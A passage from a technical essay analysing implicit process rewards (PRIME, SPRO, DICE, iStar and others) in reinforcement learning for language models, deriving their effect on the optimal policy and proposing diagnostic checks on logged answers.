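| Wrong | 50% | 20% | near 0 | near 0 | strongly negative |

Before the move, a converged reward model would have given both correct answers the same score, but this balance is unstable. Once sampling happens to favour one answer slightly, its score rises, the policy produces it more often, and the next reward model scores it even higher. Two runs that differ only in their random seeds can end up producing different answers most often, and each answer will look optimal under its own run's final objective.

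Even a reward of 0.041 can determine which of two correct answers scores higher, because the verifier gives both a reward of 1. The term is also much larger for long answers. If the policy has drifted by 0.04 nats per token over 1,000 tokens, the total is 40 nats, which gives a reward of 2 at β = 0.05.

As long as the reward model reliably gives wrong answers low scores, this reduces the variety of the policy's answers but not their accuracy. But a real reward model can't set each answer's score separately, and it scores answers largely by their wording. If it learns to give higher scores to the phrasing of the policy's usual correct answers, wrong answers with the same phrasing will score higher too. Repetition could then reduce accuracy, and this remains possible with a reward model that misorders a quarter of its pairs.

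Cui and colleagues' accuracy measure can't detect a reward for repetition, because it only compares right answers with wrong ones. A trainer can look for such a reward by checking whether, among the correct answers to each prompt, $r_\phi(y)$ rises with the policy's log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$.

Moving the reference might reduce the problem. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) replaces the fixed model in the denominator with the policy from the previous iteration. In the calculation above, the fitted reward model is the policy divided by its success rate, so dividing by the policy gives every correct answer the same score, β log(1/$p_\theta$). A correct answer no longer scores higher because the policy already gives it a high probability. However, this result assumes cross-entropy trained to convergence, while the paper uses DPO's loss,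 which keeps pushing scores apart and never converges in this way. Rewards from successive iterations also aren't comparable, because the denominator changes, so a trainer who stores answers has to keep track of two changing models.

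## Using the policy's own log-ratio as the reward

PRIME trains a second language model to supply the token rewards. Some methods avoid that cost by using the policy as its own reward model, so that each token earns

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_{t-1})}$$

These rewards still telescope, but their sum now measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. The verifier's labels affect that sum only through earlier training of the policy.

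### The sum is a KL divergence

Averaged over the policy's own answers, the total is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right] = \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Policy-gradient code treats a reward as a fixed number. That looks like a mistake here, because this reward changes with the policy's parameters. But the product rule gives

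$$\nabla_\theta \text{KL} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

and the last term is zero, for the same reason that baselines are harmless. So the policy gradient with the reward held fixed is exactly β times the gradient of the KL divergence.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive this identity for people who want to make the divergence smaller, and *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) uses it as the standard that a correct KL penalty has to meet. A penalty subtracts the term, while a self-supplied reward adds it. With a KL penalty of weight λ towards the same reference, the objective becomes

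$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_o(y)\right] - (\lambda - \beta)\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

If λ is larger than β, the run still has an ordinary KL penalty, but with the smaller coefficient λ − β. For example, λ = 0.06 and β = 0.05 leave a coefficient of 0.01. If the two are equal, they cancel and leave plain outcome training. If λ is smaller than β, training rewards the policy for moving away from the reference. With no penalty at all, the expected gradient is the same as in outcome-only training with a KL coefficient of −β.

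(The net weight λ − β is a derivation from the identity. It assumes full undiscounted returns.)

### One token, two options

Suppose the answer is a single token, A or B, and β = 1:

| Option | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Log-ratio minus its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.162 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.223 | −0.243 |

The average log-ratio is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 = 0.020, which is the KL divergence. The expected gradient for the logit of A is +0.097, so the update makes the more likely option even more likely. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises A's probability to 0.646, and ten steps raise it to 0.97. A policy that started at 0.4/0.6 would move towards B in the same way.

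When the policy equals the reference, every reward is zero, so these rewards don't change the policy. But the policy's divergence from the reference is at its minimum there, and maximizing the reward increases it, so any small deviation, whether from the verifier or from sampling noise, will grow.

A verifier can stop this. If B is the correct answer, the outcome reward contributes −0.240 to the gradient for A's logit, which outweighs the +0.097 from the self-supplied reward. The self-supplied reward outweighs the outcome reward once β times the gap between the log-ratios exceeds 1, which happens here when A's probability passes 73%. The threshold of 1/β nats is the same as for a separate reward model, but the self-supplied reward itself widens the gap.

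### Where the push leads

The KL divergence is convex in the policy's probabilities, so it is largest for a policy that always writes the same answer $y$. The reward for such a policy is β log(1/$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$), so the global maximum puts all the probability on the answer least likely under the reference. For text, that answer is a long string of near-random tokens. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a token drawn uniformly at random has a negative log-probability of at least 11.8 nats under the reference, on average. At β = 0.05, two such tokens add about 1.2 to the reward, more than a verifier gives for a correct answer.

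Gradient ascent is unlikely to get there, because the policy almost never samples such text. Every policy that always writes one answer is a local maximum of the divergence, and training moves towards an answer whose probability is already higher than under the reference. For example, if the reference gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.1, always writing B gives a reward of 2.303 and always writing A gives only 0.105. A policy at 0.95/0.05 still moves towards A, while one at 0.8/0.2 moves towards B, even though it writes A four times as often. In the second case, the policy's entropy (the spread of its choices) rises until B reaches 50%, then falls.

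Amplifying the tilt has some merit. In a run with a verifier, much of the tilt comes from earlier updates on the verifier's reward, so the extra reward may act a little like momentum in an optimiser. But it amplifies stylistic drift and sampling accidents just as readily.

### Self-guided process reward optimisation

*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* proposes SPRO, the best-known method of this kind. SPRO starts from the identity in *From r to Q* that expresses the optimal policy's log-ratio as a shaped task reward, and replaces the optimal policy with the current one. The paper argues that training moves the policy towards the optimum, so the policy's log-ratio should be at least as accurate as a separate reward model's.

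The substitution is algebraically valid, but the identity then applies to the reward for which the current policy is optimal. As with a separate reward model, that reward may not resemble the verifier's.

SPRO doesn't use the plain return, however. To GRPO's outcome advantage it adds

$$q_t - \text{mean}(q_t)$$

where $q_t$ is the prefix score up to and including the current token. The mean covers the answers in the group that are long enough to have a token at position $t$. If only one answer reaches that position, the term is zero.

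Since $q_t = q_{t-1} + r_t$, the older part $q_{t-1}$ is a baseline, and so are the other answers' scores. Only the single-token reward $r_t$ affects the expected gradient, scaled by $1 - 1/N_t$ for $N_t$ answers at that position. By a formula in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), $r_t$ then contributes β times the gradient of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at that prefix. So SPRO still pushes the policy away from the reference, but one token at a time, ignoring how a token affects later divergence. Tang and Munos call the corresponding penalty gradient partial for this reason. (This analysis of SPRO is a derivation. It leaves out clipping and the division of the loss by answer length.)

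The published results are nevertheless good. After 432 steps from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Average over seven benchmarks | Average length on MATH-500 | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.6 | 951 | – |
| GRPO, outcome only | 32.3 | 927 | 272 |
| PRIME | 33.4 | 920 | 1,068 |
| SPRO | 36.6 | 685 | 228 |

SPRO outscores GRPO by an average of 5.6 points on the five maths benchmarks and 0.9 points on the two coding benchmarks (recomputed from the published scores). On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SPRO scores 22.4 and GRPO scores 21.0. The tables have no error bars.

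The ablation is more revealing than the main result. It first used the raw log-ratio as the process reward, with PRIME's way of subtracting the mean:

| Process reward | Step 120 | Step 160 | Step 400 | Step 412 | Step 596 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log-ratio | 35.6% | 11.4% | – | – | – |
| Prefix score | 33.8% | 35.8% | 38.4% | 11.1% | – |
| Prefix score minus mean at same position (SPRO) | 33.8% | 35.4% | 38.7% | 38.5% | 39.9% |

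The model started at about 23%, so both collapses left it worse than before training. The KL identity gives reason to expect the first collapse, although the length term added by PRIME's mean subtraction may also have contributed. The second collapse is a reason for caution about the third row, because the two prefix-score runs had nearly the same accuracy at step 400 and one of them had failed by step 412. SPRO's run lasted at least to step 596, but its expected push has the same sign, so it isn't clear whether the method prevents the collapse or postpones it.

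The sign of the KL term in SPRO's reward could change how its results are interpreted. The appendix reports that the coefficient of the KL loss is 0 but that a KL term is enabled in the *reward*, "aligned with" the definition of the prefix score. Training code normally subtracts such a term, while the definition adds it. If the runs subtracted it, they used something closer to an ordinary KL penalty, which would fit the stable, high entropy that the paper reports. Anyone building on SPRO would benefit from checking the sign in the code.

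*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) independently tests this signal. It measures the cosine between the direction that raises expected accuracy and the token-level part of a reward's update, which is the part that reweighting whole answers can't reproduce. The cosine was 0.84 for a reward estimated by sampling continuations from each step. It was −0.01 ± 0.08 for the policy's own log-ratio, no better than for the sampled reward shuffled at random within each answer.

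This was a gradient test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, not a training run with the log-ratio, and it did not cover the part of the update that weights whole answers. Even the reward with a cosine of 0.84 scored 12.4 points below outcome-only training when its weight was large. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute SPRO's gains to better credit for individual tokens. Shorter answers, a different effective step size or the sign of the KL term could explain them instead.

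### Tying the sign to the verifier

*EP-GRPO* also takes its token signal from the policy's divergence from the reference, but sets the sign according to the outcome. In a correct answer, tokens get a positive signal if the policy has made them more likely than they were under the reference, and a negative signal if it has made them less likely. The signs are reversed in a wrong answer.

Applied to the one-token example with B correct, the sign rule alone gives A −0.182 and B −0.223. The gradient for A's logit falls from +0.097 to +0.010, so the rule removes most of the self-amplification. But it also leaves almost no information about which option is right, so the outcome advantage has to supply it. (This calculation ignores the method's later normalisation.)

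The rule protects least when every answer in a group is correct. The outcome advantage is then zero and the log-ratio keeps a positive sign in every answer, so the policy is rewarded by its own log-ratio with no outcome signal to oppose it. *EP-GRPO* presents learning from groups with identical rewards as an advantage, since 58.8% of the steps in a GRPO run on MATH produced such groups. SPRO instead favours prompts that pass the accuracy filter used in PRIME.

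### Freezing an earlier checkpoint

If the numerator is a saved copy of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the reward for a given answer no longer changes during training. The copy is then an ordinary fixed reward model, and with a KL penalty the optimum is the previously derived geometric mixture of the two models.

Research on distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher, uses the same formula with the teacher in the numerator. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives it for the next token. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) adds that a reward weight above the penalty weight can sometimes make the student better than the teacher.

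With the live policy in the numerator of the log-ratio, the same objective reduces to (β − λ) times the KL divergence, so it no longer pushes the policy in the teacher's direction. The table continues the one-token example without a verifier, using derived values. The policy and the frozen copy both start at 0.6/0.4.

| β/λ | Final probability of A, frozen copy | Final probability of A, live policy |
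|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | stays at 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | approaches 1 |

The first gradient step is identical in both columns because both numerators are still the same model. After that, the frozen reward keeps the same gap between A and B, while the live reward changes with the policy. If the policy started at 0.4/0.6 with the same frozen copy, the middle column would not change, but the live policy would end at 0.50, 0.40 and nearly 0.

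Despite its name, *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses a frozen reward. This reward is given at the last token and is the log-ratio between a model fine-tuned on example answers and the pretrained model it came from. PPO then continues training from the fine-tuned model with a KL penalty. The optimum depends on the reference model in that penalty. If the reference were the pretrained model and the penalty had weight 1, the fine-tuned model would already be optimal. With the fine-tuned model as the reference, the optimum lies further in the direction of the first fine-tuning, which is the paper's stated goal.

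On Mistral-7B, the average over four benchmarks rose from 29.96 after fine-tuning to 32.43 after PPO, while fine-tuning for longer lowered it to 24.22. Most of the gain came from instruction following and chat. Accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school maths problems, rose only from 46.5% to 46.9%. The comparison doesn't include a run trained on a verifier's reward.

### Refreshing the copy between rounds

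Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, freeze the reward within a round and replace it between rounds. Their method, DICE, starts from a model already trained with DPO on human preferences. In round $k$, the latest policy writes 16 answers per prompt, and each answer's score is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{k-1}(y)}{\pi_{k-2}(y)} - \alpha |y|$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The best and worst answers form a preference pair, and DPO trains the next policy on these pairs.

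Without the length term, and with an exact optimum under a KL penalty of weight β towards $\pi_{k-1}$, each round would repeat the previous round's change in log-probabilities. If the probabilities of A and B went from 0.5/0.5 to 0.6/0.4 in one round, the probability of A would rise to 0.69 and then 0.77 in the next two. The log-odds of A would still grow, but only by a fixed amount per round. This is a derivation, and DICE's best-and-worst pairs only approximate the exact optimum it assumes.

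As safeguards, DICE penalizes length and takes half its training pairs from the original human preferences. The results for Zephyr-7B after one round show how much DICE depends on these safeguards. The win rates come from a GPT-4-Turbo judge and are corrected for length.

| Training | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7% | – |
| More DPO on the human preferences | 13.4% | – |
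| Own log-ratio, no safeguards | 13.3% | 2,570 |
| With human preferences mixed in | 15.9% | 2,600 |
| With the length penalty | 18.9% | 2,109 |
| With both | 19.0% | 1,848 |

Training with the raw log-ratio as the reward did no better than further training on the old data. The log-ratio does contain information about quality, since its rankings of 500 pairs of the model's own answers matched GPT-4o's 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a conventional reward model trained on the same preferences. But before the length penalty, the answers it ranked higher were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it ranked lower.

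A second round with both safeguards raised the win rate to 20.7%, and two rounds on a Llama-3 model raised it from 18.2% to 27.6%. Chen and colleagues saw no further improvement after three rounds and warn that the process can collapse if the first implicit reward is poor.

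## Judging a training run

Implicit process rewards have often, but not always, produced higher benchmark scores than outcome-only training. A trainer can't tell from a score whether the added reward changed the optimal policy, but can find out by running a few checks on saved answers.

### PRIME's headline result

Cui and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base on 230,000 example answers, then trained it with PRIME, which adds the log-ratio to the verifier's reward and keeps updating the reward model. The baseline uses the same leave-one-out estimator (RLOO) with the verifier's reward alone. The published averages cover five maths and two coding benchmarks:

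| Training | Steps | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 28.8 |
| Outcome only | 240 | 36.9 |
| PRIME | 80 | 36.8 |
| PRIME | 160 | 36.5 |
| PRIME | 240 | 41.0 |
| PRIME | 320 | 41.7 |
| PRIME | 592 | 43.9 |

In their main comparison, Cui and colleagues report average scores of 41.0 for PRIME and 36.9 for the outcome-only run at 240 steps. However, the seven scores they print for the outcome-only run average 38.1. The other rows match their printed averages to within 0.2. Unless one of the seven scores is a misprint, PRIME's lead is 2.9 points instead of 4.1.

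PRIME's average fell slightly between steps 80 and 160, then rose 4.5 points by step 240. With that much movement between checkpoints, a lead of 3 or 4 points at a single checkpoint is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is somewhat stronger because PRIME also improved the other three estimators at step 240. PPO rose from 35.8 to 39.4, and the other two gained just under 2 points each.

PRIME's claimed 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency is measured by reward on training prompts. Each PRIME step takes 28% longer, so the speed-up in training time is about twofold. The overhead shrinks when answers are long, because generation then takes up more of each step. Cui and colleagues report an overhead of about 18% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that writes long chains of reasoning.

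In longer runs of 800 sampling rounds, PRIME led the outcome-only run by 3.7%, and with 16 answers per prompt instead of 4, it led by about 4.4%. If PRIME only gave the policy a head start, the lead should shrink with more training. It hadn't shrunk by round 800, but the runs may not have converged.

Cui and colleagues also skipped the fine-tuning and trained the base model directly. It overtook Qwen's own instruction-tuned version within 32 steps, then levelled off at around 50 steps. They suspect this happened because the answers had become less diverse. A reward that favours the policy's most common correct answers, as derived in the section on online updates, would reduce diversity. Ordinary outcome training can also reduce it, and the experiment has no outcome-only run to compare with.

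### PRIME as another group's baseline

In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used PRIME as a baseline for their own method, which infers a reward from an expert's example solutions. They trained two smaller models on 7,000 maths problems and then 7,000 coding problems, and tested them on the same seven benchmarks as Cui and colleagues. The averages for these runs are recomputed from the individual scores. The table also includes a result from *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, where the task is to find and buy a product on a simulated shopping site.

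| Experiment | Starting model | Outcome-only RLOO | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, fine-tuned | 38.1 (printed as 36.9) | 41.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 29.6 | 28.6 |
| Wu and colleagues, seven benchmarks | Qwen3-4B-Base | 37.6 | 37.0 |
| WebShop, success rate | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.4 | 81.5 |

In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, PRIME did slightly worse than RLOO overall on both models. On the 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse in maths but better in coding, and the reverse was true on the other model.

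These differences are small enough to be noise. *rePIRL* reports in its text that its method leads RLOO by 2.8 points in maths on the smaller model, but its main table shows a lead of 1.8. An ablation table lists lower scores for the same RLOO baseline, averaging 30.7 instead of 31.7, which would explain the 2.8. The baseline's average therefore varies by one point within the same paper, about as much as PRIME's deficit.

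The runs were also short, at about 110 steps per subject (two passes over 7,000 problems in batches of 128), compared with PRIME's 240. But a method whose main claimed advantage is fast learning should do well in a short run.

Wu and colleagues also object to PRIME's theory. In their Proposition 4, they state that the log-ratio can serve as both a process reward and an outcome reward only if the outcome reward is the episode's total reward and each token's reward equals the change in value from one prefix to the next. They call these strong assumptions, especially the first, because under it PRIME merely spreads the outcome reward over the steps.

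The second assumption isn't much of a restriction. If "value" means the prefix score, it holds for any two language models because the sum telescopes. The first assumption is more useful as a criticism, but it understates the problem. PRIME adds a second, learned total to the verifier's reward, and nothing forces the two to agree. If it only spread the verifier's reward over the tokens, it would preserve the optimal policy.

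### Step rewards for agents

The shopping result is stronger evidence for PRIME because it averages three random seeds and comes from a different group. But PRIME beat GRPO, the best outcome-only method in that comparison, by only 1.4 points (81.5 against 80.1).

That experiment mainly tested iStar, the method proposed in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*. Each agent step consists of some reasoning and an action. iStar computes one log-ratio per step, standardises the step rewards across the group, and adds them, weighted by α, to the outcome advantage. It updates the reward model throughout the run and uses no KL penalty.

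With RLOO, iStar reached a success rate of 86.5% on WebShop. On VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle shown as images, it raised success from 86.3% to 91.7%. Each score is the method's best on the validation tasks, which inflates every method's result somewhat, and those of noisy methods most. PRIME was not tested on the puzzle because, according to the paper, it works only with binary outcome rewards. That seems too strict, since PRIME's own coding runs used the fraction of tests passed as the reward.

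iStar differs from PRIME in its loss, its reference model and the length of a step, so its 5-point lead on WebShop doesn't show which change helped. It also gives each step only its own reward, without the rewards of later steps, so the rewards never add up to a total for the whole trajectory.

What it optimises instead follows from a short derivation, which isn't in the paper. The reference in iStar is the policy that has just generated the trajectories. Before standardisation, the expected gradient of the step reward at a given point in the interaction is therefore

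$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a)}{\pi_\theta(a)}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\right] = -\beta\, \nabla_\theta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$$

where $a$ is the text of the step. The step rewards pull the policy towards the reward model, much as distillation would. Standardising the rewards cancels β, so α controls the strength of the pull. Someone who uses iStar should therefore test how well the reward model performs the task itself, because the policy is learning to imitate it.

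### An early case with human preferences

*DPO Meets PPO* (2024) introduced Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) for training on human preferences. RTO first trains a model with DPO, then runs PPO with the token rewards from that model. On two chat benchmarks, it beat ordinary PPO, which gives one reward per answer, by 7.5 points (AlpacaEval 2) and 4.1 points (Arena-Hard).

This setting has no verifier. The paper's summary describes using PPO to train the policy on token rewards from a model already trained with DPO. In that description, the token rewards replace the reward for the whole answer. If an implementation also keeps a whole-answer reward, the analysis of added rewards applies instead.

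With pure replacement and a KL weight equal to β, the best possible policy is the DPO model that supplied the rewards. RTO can still outperform ordinary PPO, because ordinary PPO learns from a different reward. But that difference means the comparison doesn't show whether RTO gained from having a reward at every token or from having a better total reward for each answer.

### What a higher score is evidence for

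A benchmark score measures the policy that training reached after a certain number of steps, so it does not show whether a reward preserves the optimal policy, which training may never reach. Devlin and Kudenko's random potentials preserved the optimum but lowered the score by slowing learning in the maze. A reward can also raise the score while changing the optimum, for instance by favouring one style of correct answer that the policy can learn quickly.

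PRIME's results are evidence of faster, and perhaps better, learning in the setting Cui and colleagues tested. They don't support the claim that the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. That claim is false whenever two correct answers to the same prompt have different values of $r_\phi(y)$.

Whether the change does any harm is a practical question, and a trainer can investigate it with logged answers.

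### Reversals, with a worked example

The checks require sampling several new answers per prompt from the current policy. For each answer, the trainer should save the verifier's score, the answer's length, whether it hit the length limit, its log-probability under both the policy and the reference, and $r_\phi(y)$ from the copy of the reward model used in training.

The table shows a group of four answers to one prompt, with invented numbers and β = 0.05. The last column is each answer's total minus the group mean of 0.9.

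| Answer | Tokens | $r_o(y)$ | Log-ratio in nats | $r_\phi(y)$ | Total | Total minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 400 | 1 | 12 | 0.6 | 1.6 | +0.7 |
| B, correct | 900 | 1 | −4 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| C, wrong | 1,000 | 0 | 22 | 1.1 | 1.1 | +0.2 |
| D, wrong | 500 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

C is wrong but has a higher total than B, which is correct. A still has the highest total, so the optimal policy for these four answers remains correct. But the next update will make B less likely and C more likely. If the policy hadn't sampled A, C would have had the highest total in the group.

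Halving the weight of $r_\phi(y)$ brings the totals to 1.3, 0.9, 0.55 and 0.05. B now scores higher than C, and subtracting the mean of 0.7 gives both of their advantages the right sign. Subtracting $r_\phi(y)$ at the last token would restore totals of 1, 1, 0 and 0.

Among prompts with both right and wrong answers, a trainer should count how often any wrong answer has a higher total reward than a right one, and how often a wrong answer has the highest total. The first count measures how often training receives a misleading comparison. The second case is more serious because a policy that maximized reward over the sampled answers would choose a wrong one. If either happens more than occasionally, the trainer should first reduce the weight of the process reward. If the reversals persist, the trainer should apply the last-token repair or use the reward model only as a baseline.

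A rate of 5% measured on 200 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so an ordinary training batch is enough to spot a large problem but not to track small changes.

The totals have to include every change the training code makes to the rewards. In the example, subtracting PRIME's per-token mean at every token changes the four totals to 1.46, −0.04, 0.61 and −0.30, which increases C's lead over B from 0.3 to 0.65. For methods that use full returns with γ = 1 and no learned value model, comparing the first tokens' advantages is a convenient way to catch such effects.

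### Spread among correct answers

In the example, A's reward is 0.8 higher than B's, although both are correct. That difference is nearly as large as the verifier's gap of 1 between correct and incorrect answers. A trainer can compute the standard deviation of $r_\phi(y)$ among the correct answers to each prompt and compare it with that gap.

A large spread means the reward strongly favors some correct answers over others. The quickest way to find out what it favors is to read the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. If the preferred answers have clearer reasoning, the trainer may want to keep the reward and accept the changed objective. If they merely use certain phrases, the reward model is better used as a baseline.

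If the preferred answers are the ones the policy already favours, a KL penalty or a more recent reference model may help (see the section on online updates). Cui and colleagues replaced the fixed reference's probabilities in the denominator with the current policy's saved probabilities and got similar training rewards, so changing the reference may do little harm. They didn't report how the change affected diversity.

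### Correlation with length

A simple correlation between $r_\phi(y)$ and length can be misleading. Wrong answers are often longer, so even a perfect reward model may appear to penalize length. A test for length bias should compare answers to the same prompt that have the same verifier score.

The slope is more informative than the correlation coefficient because it can be compared with the verifier's reward. At 0.0005 per token, an extra 1,000 tokens add half as much reward as a correct answer. A positive slope rewards padding, and a negative one may train the policy to leave out necessary work.

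If the slope is already present in $r_\phi(y)$, the reward model has learned it, and training on pairs of similar length may help. If it appears only in the totals from the training code, the likely cause is a per-token mean or division by length. A missing reference model also produces a slope. Answers that hit the length limit need to be checked separately.

### Accuracy on fresh answers

In the four-answer example, the reward model using $r_\phi(y)$ alone correctly ranks only one of the four pairs of right and wrong answers (25%), placing A above D.

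The reward model's accuracy has to be measured on a batch of answers before the model trains on them, because its later scores partly reflect their labels. When Cui and colleagues scored each batch again after updating the reward model on it, accuracy rose, but the policy's training rewards stayed about the same.

If accuracy starts high and then falls, the policy has probably moved away from the answers the reward model was trained on, and the trainer should update the reward model more often. If accuracy is close to 50% from the beginning, more answers per prompt or a different initial checkpoint may help. A bigger reward model is less promising. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, Cui and colleagues got average maths scores of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8 from reward models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Switching from cross-entropy to DPO also made almost no difference, with scores of 32.4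 and 32.3 after 96 steps.

Accuracy ignores the size of the scores, so it doesn't replace the count of reversals. A reward model with 60% accuracy is harmless, though probably not useful, if its scores differ by only a hundredth. One with 95% accuracy can still do damage if the remaining 5% includes a wrong answer with a very high score, because reinforcement learning will push the policy toward that answer.

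### Divergence from the reference

The average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over fresh answers estimates the policy's KL divergence from the reference. Some increase is normal because learning changes the policy. Comparing a run with an outcome-only run at the same accuracy is more useful than comparing them at the same step, since a faster learner should move further from the reference per step.

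If the divergence keeps growing after the verifier's reward has stopped improving, the policy may be increasing $r_\phi(y)$ through changes unrelated to correctness. The obvious responses are to add a KL penalty, reduce the weight on the process reward, or use an earlier checkpoint.

When the policy supplies its own rewards, the average process reward is β times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model. The trainer therefore needs the verifier's score on held-out prompts to know whether the policy is improving.
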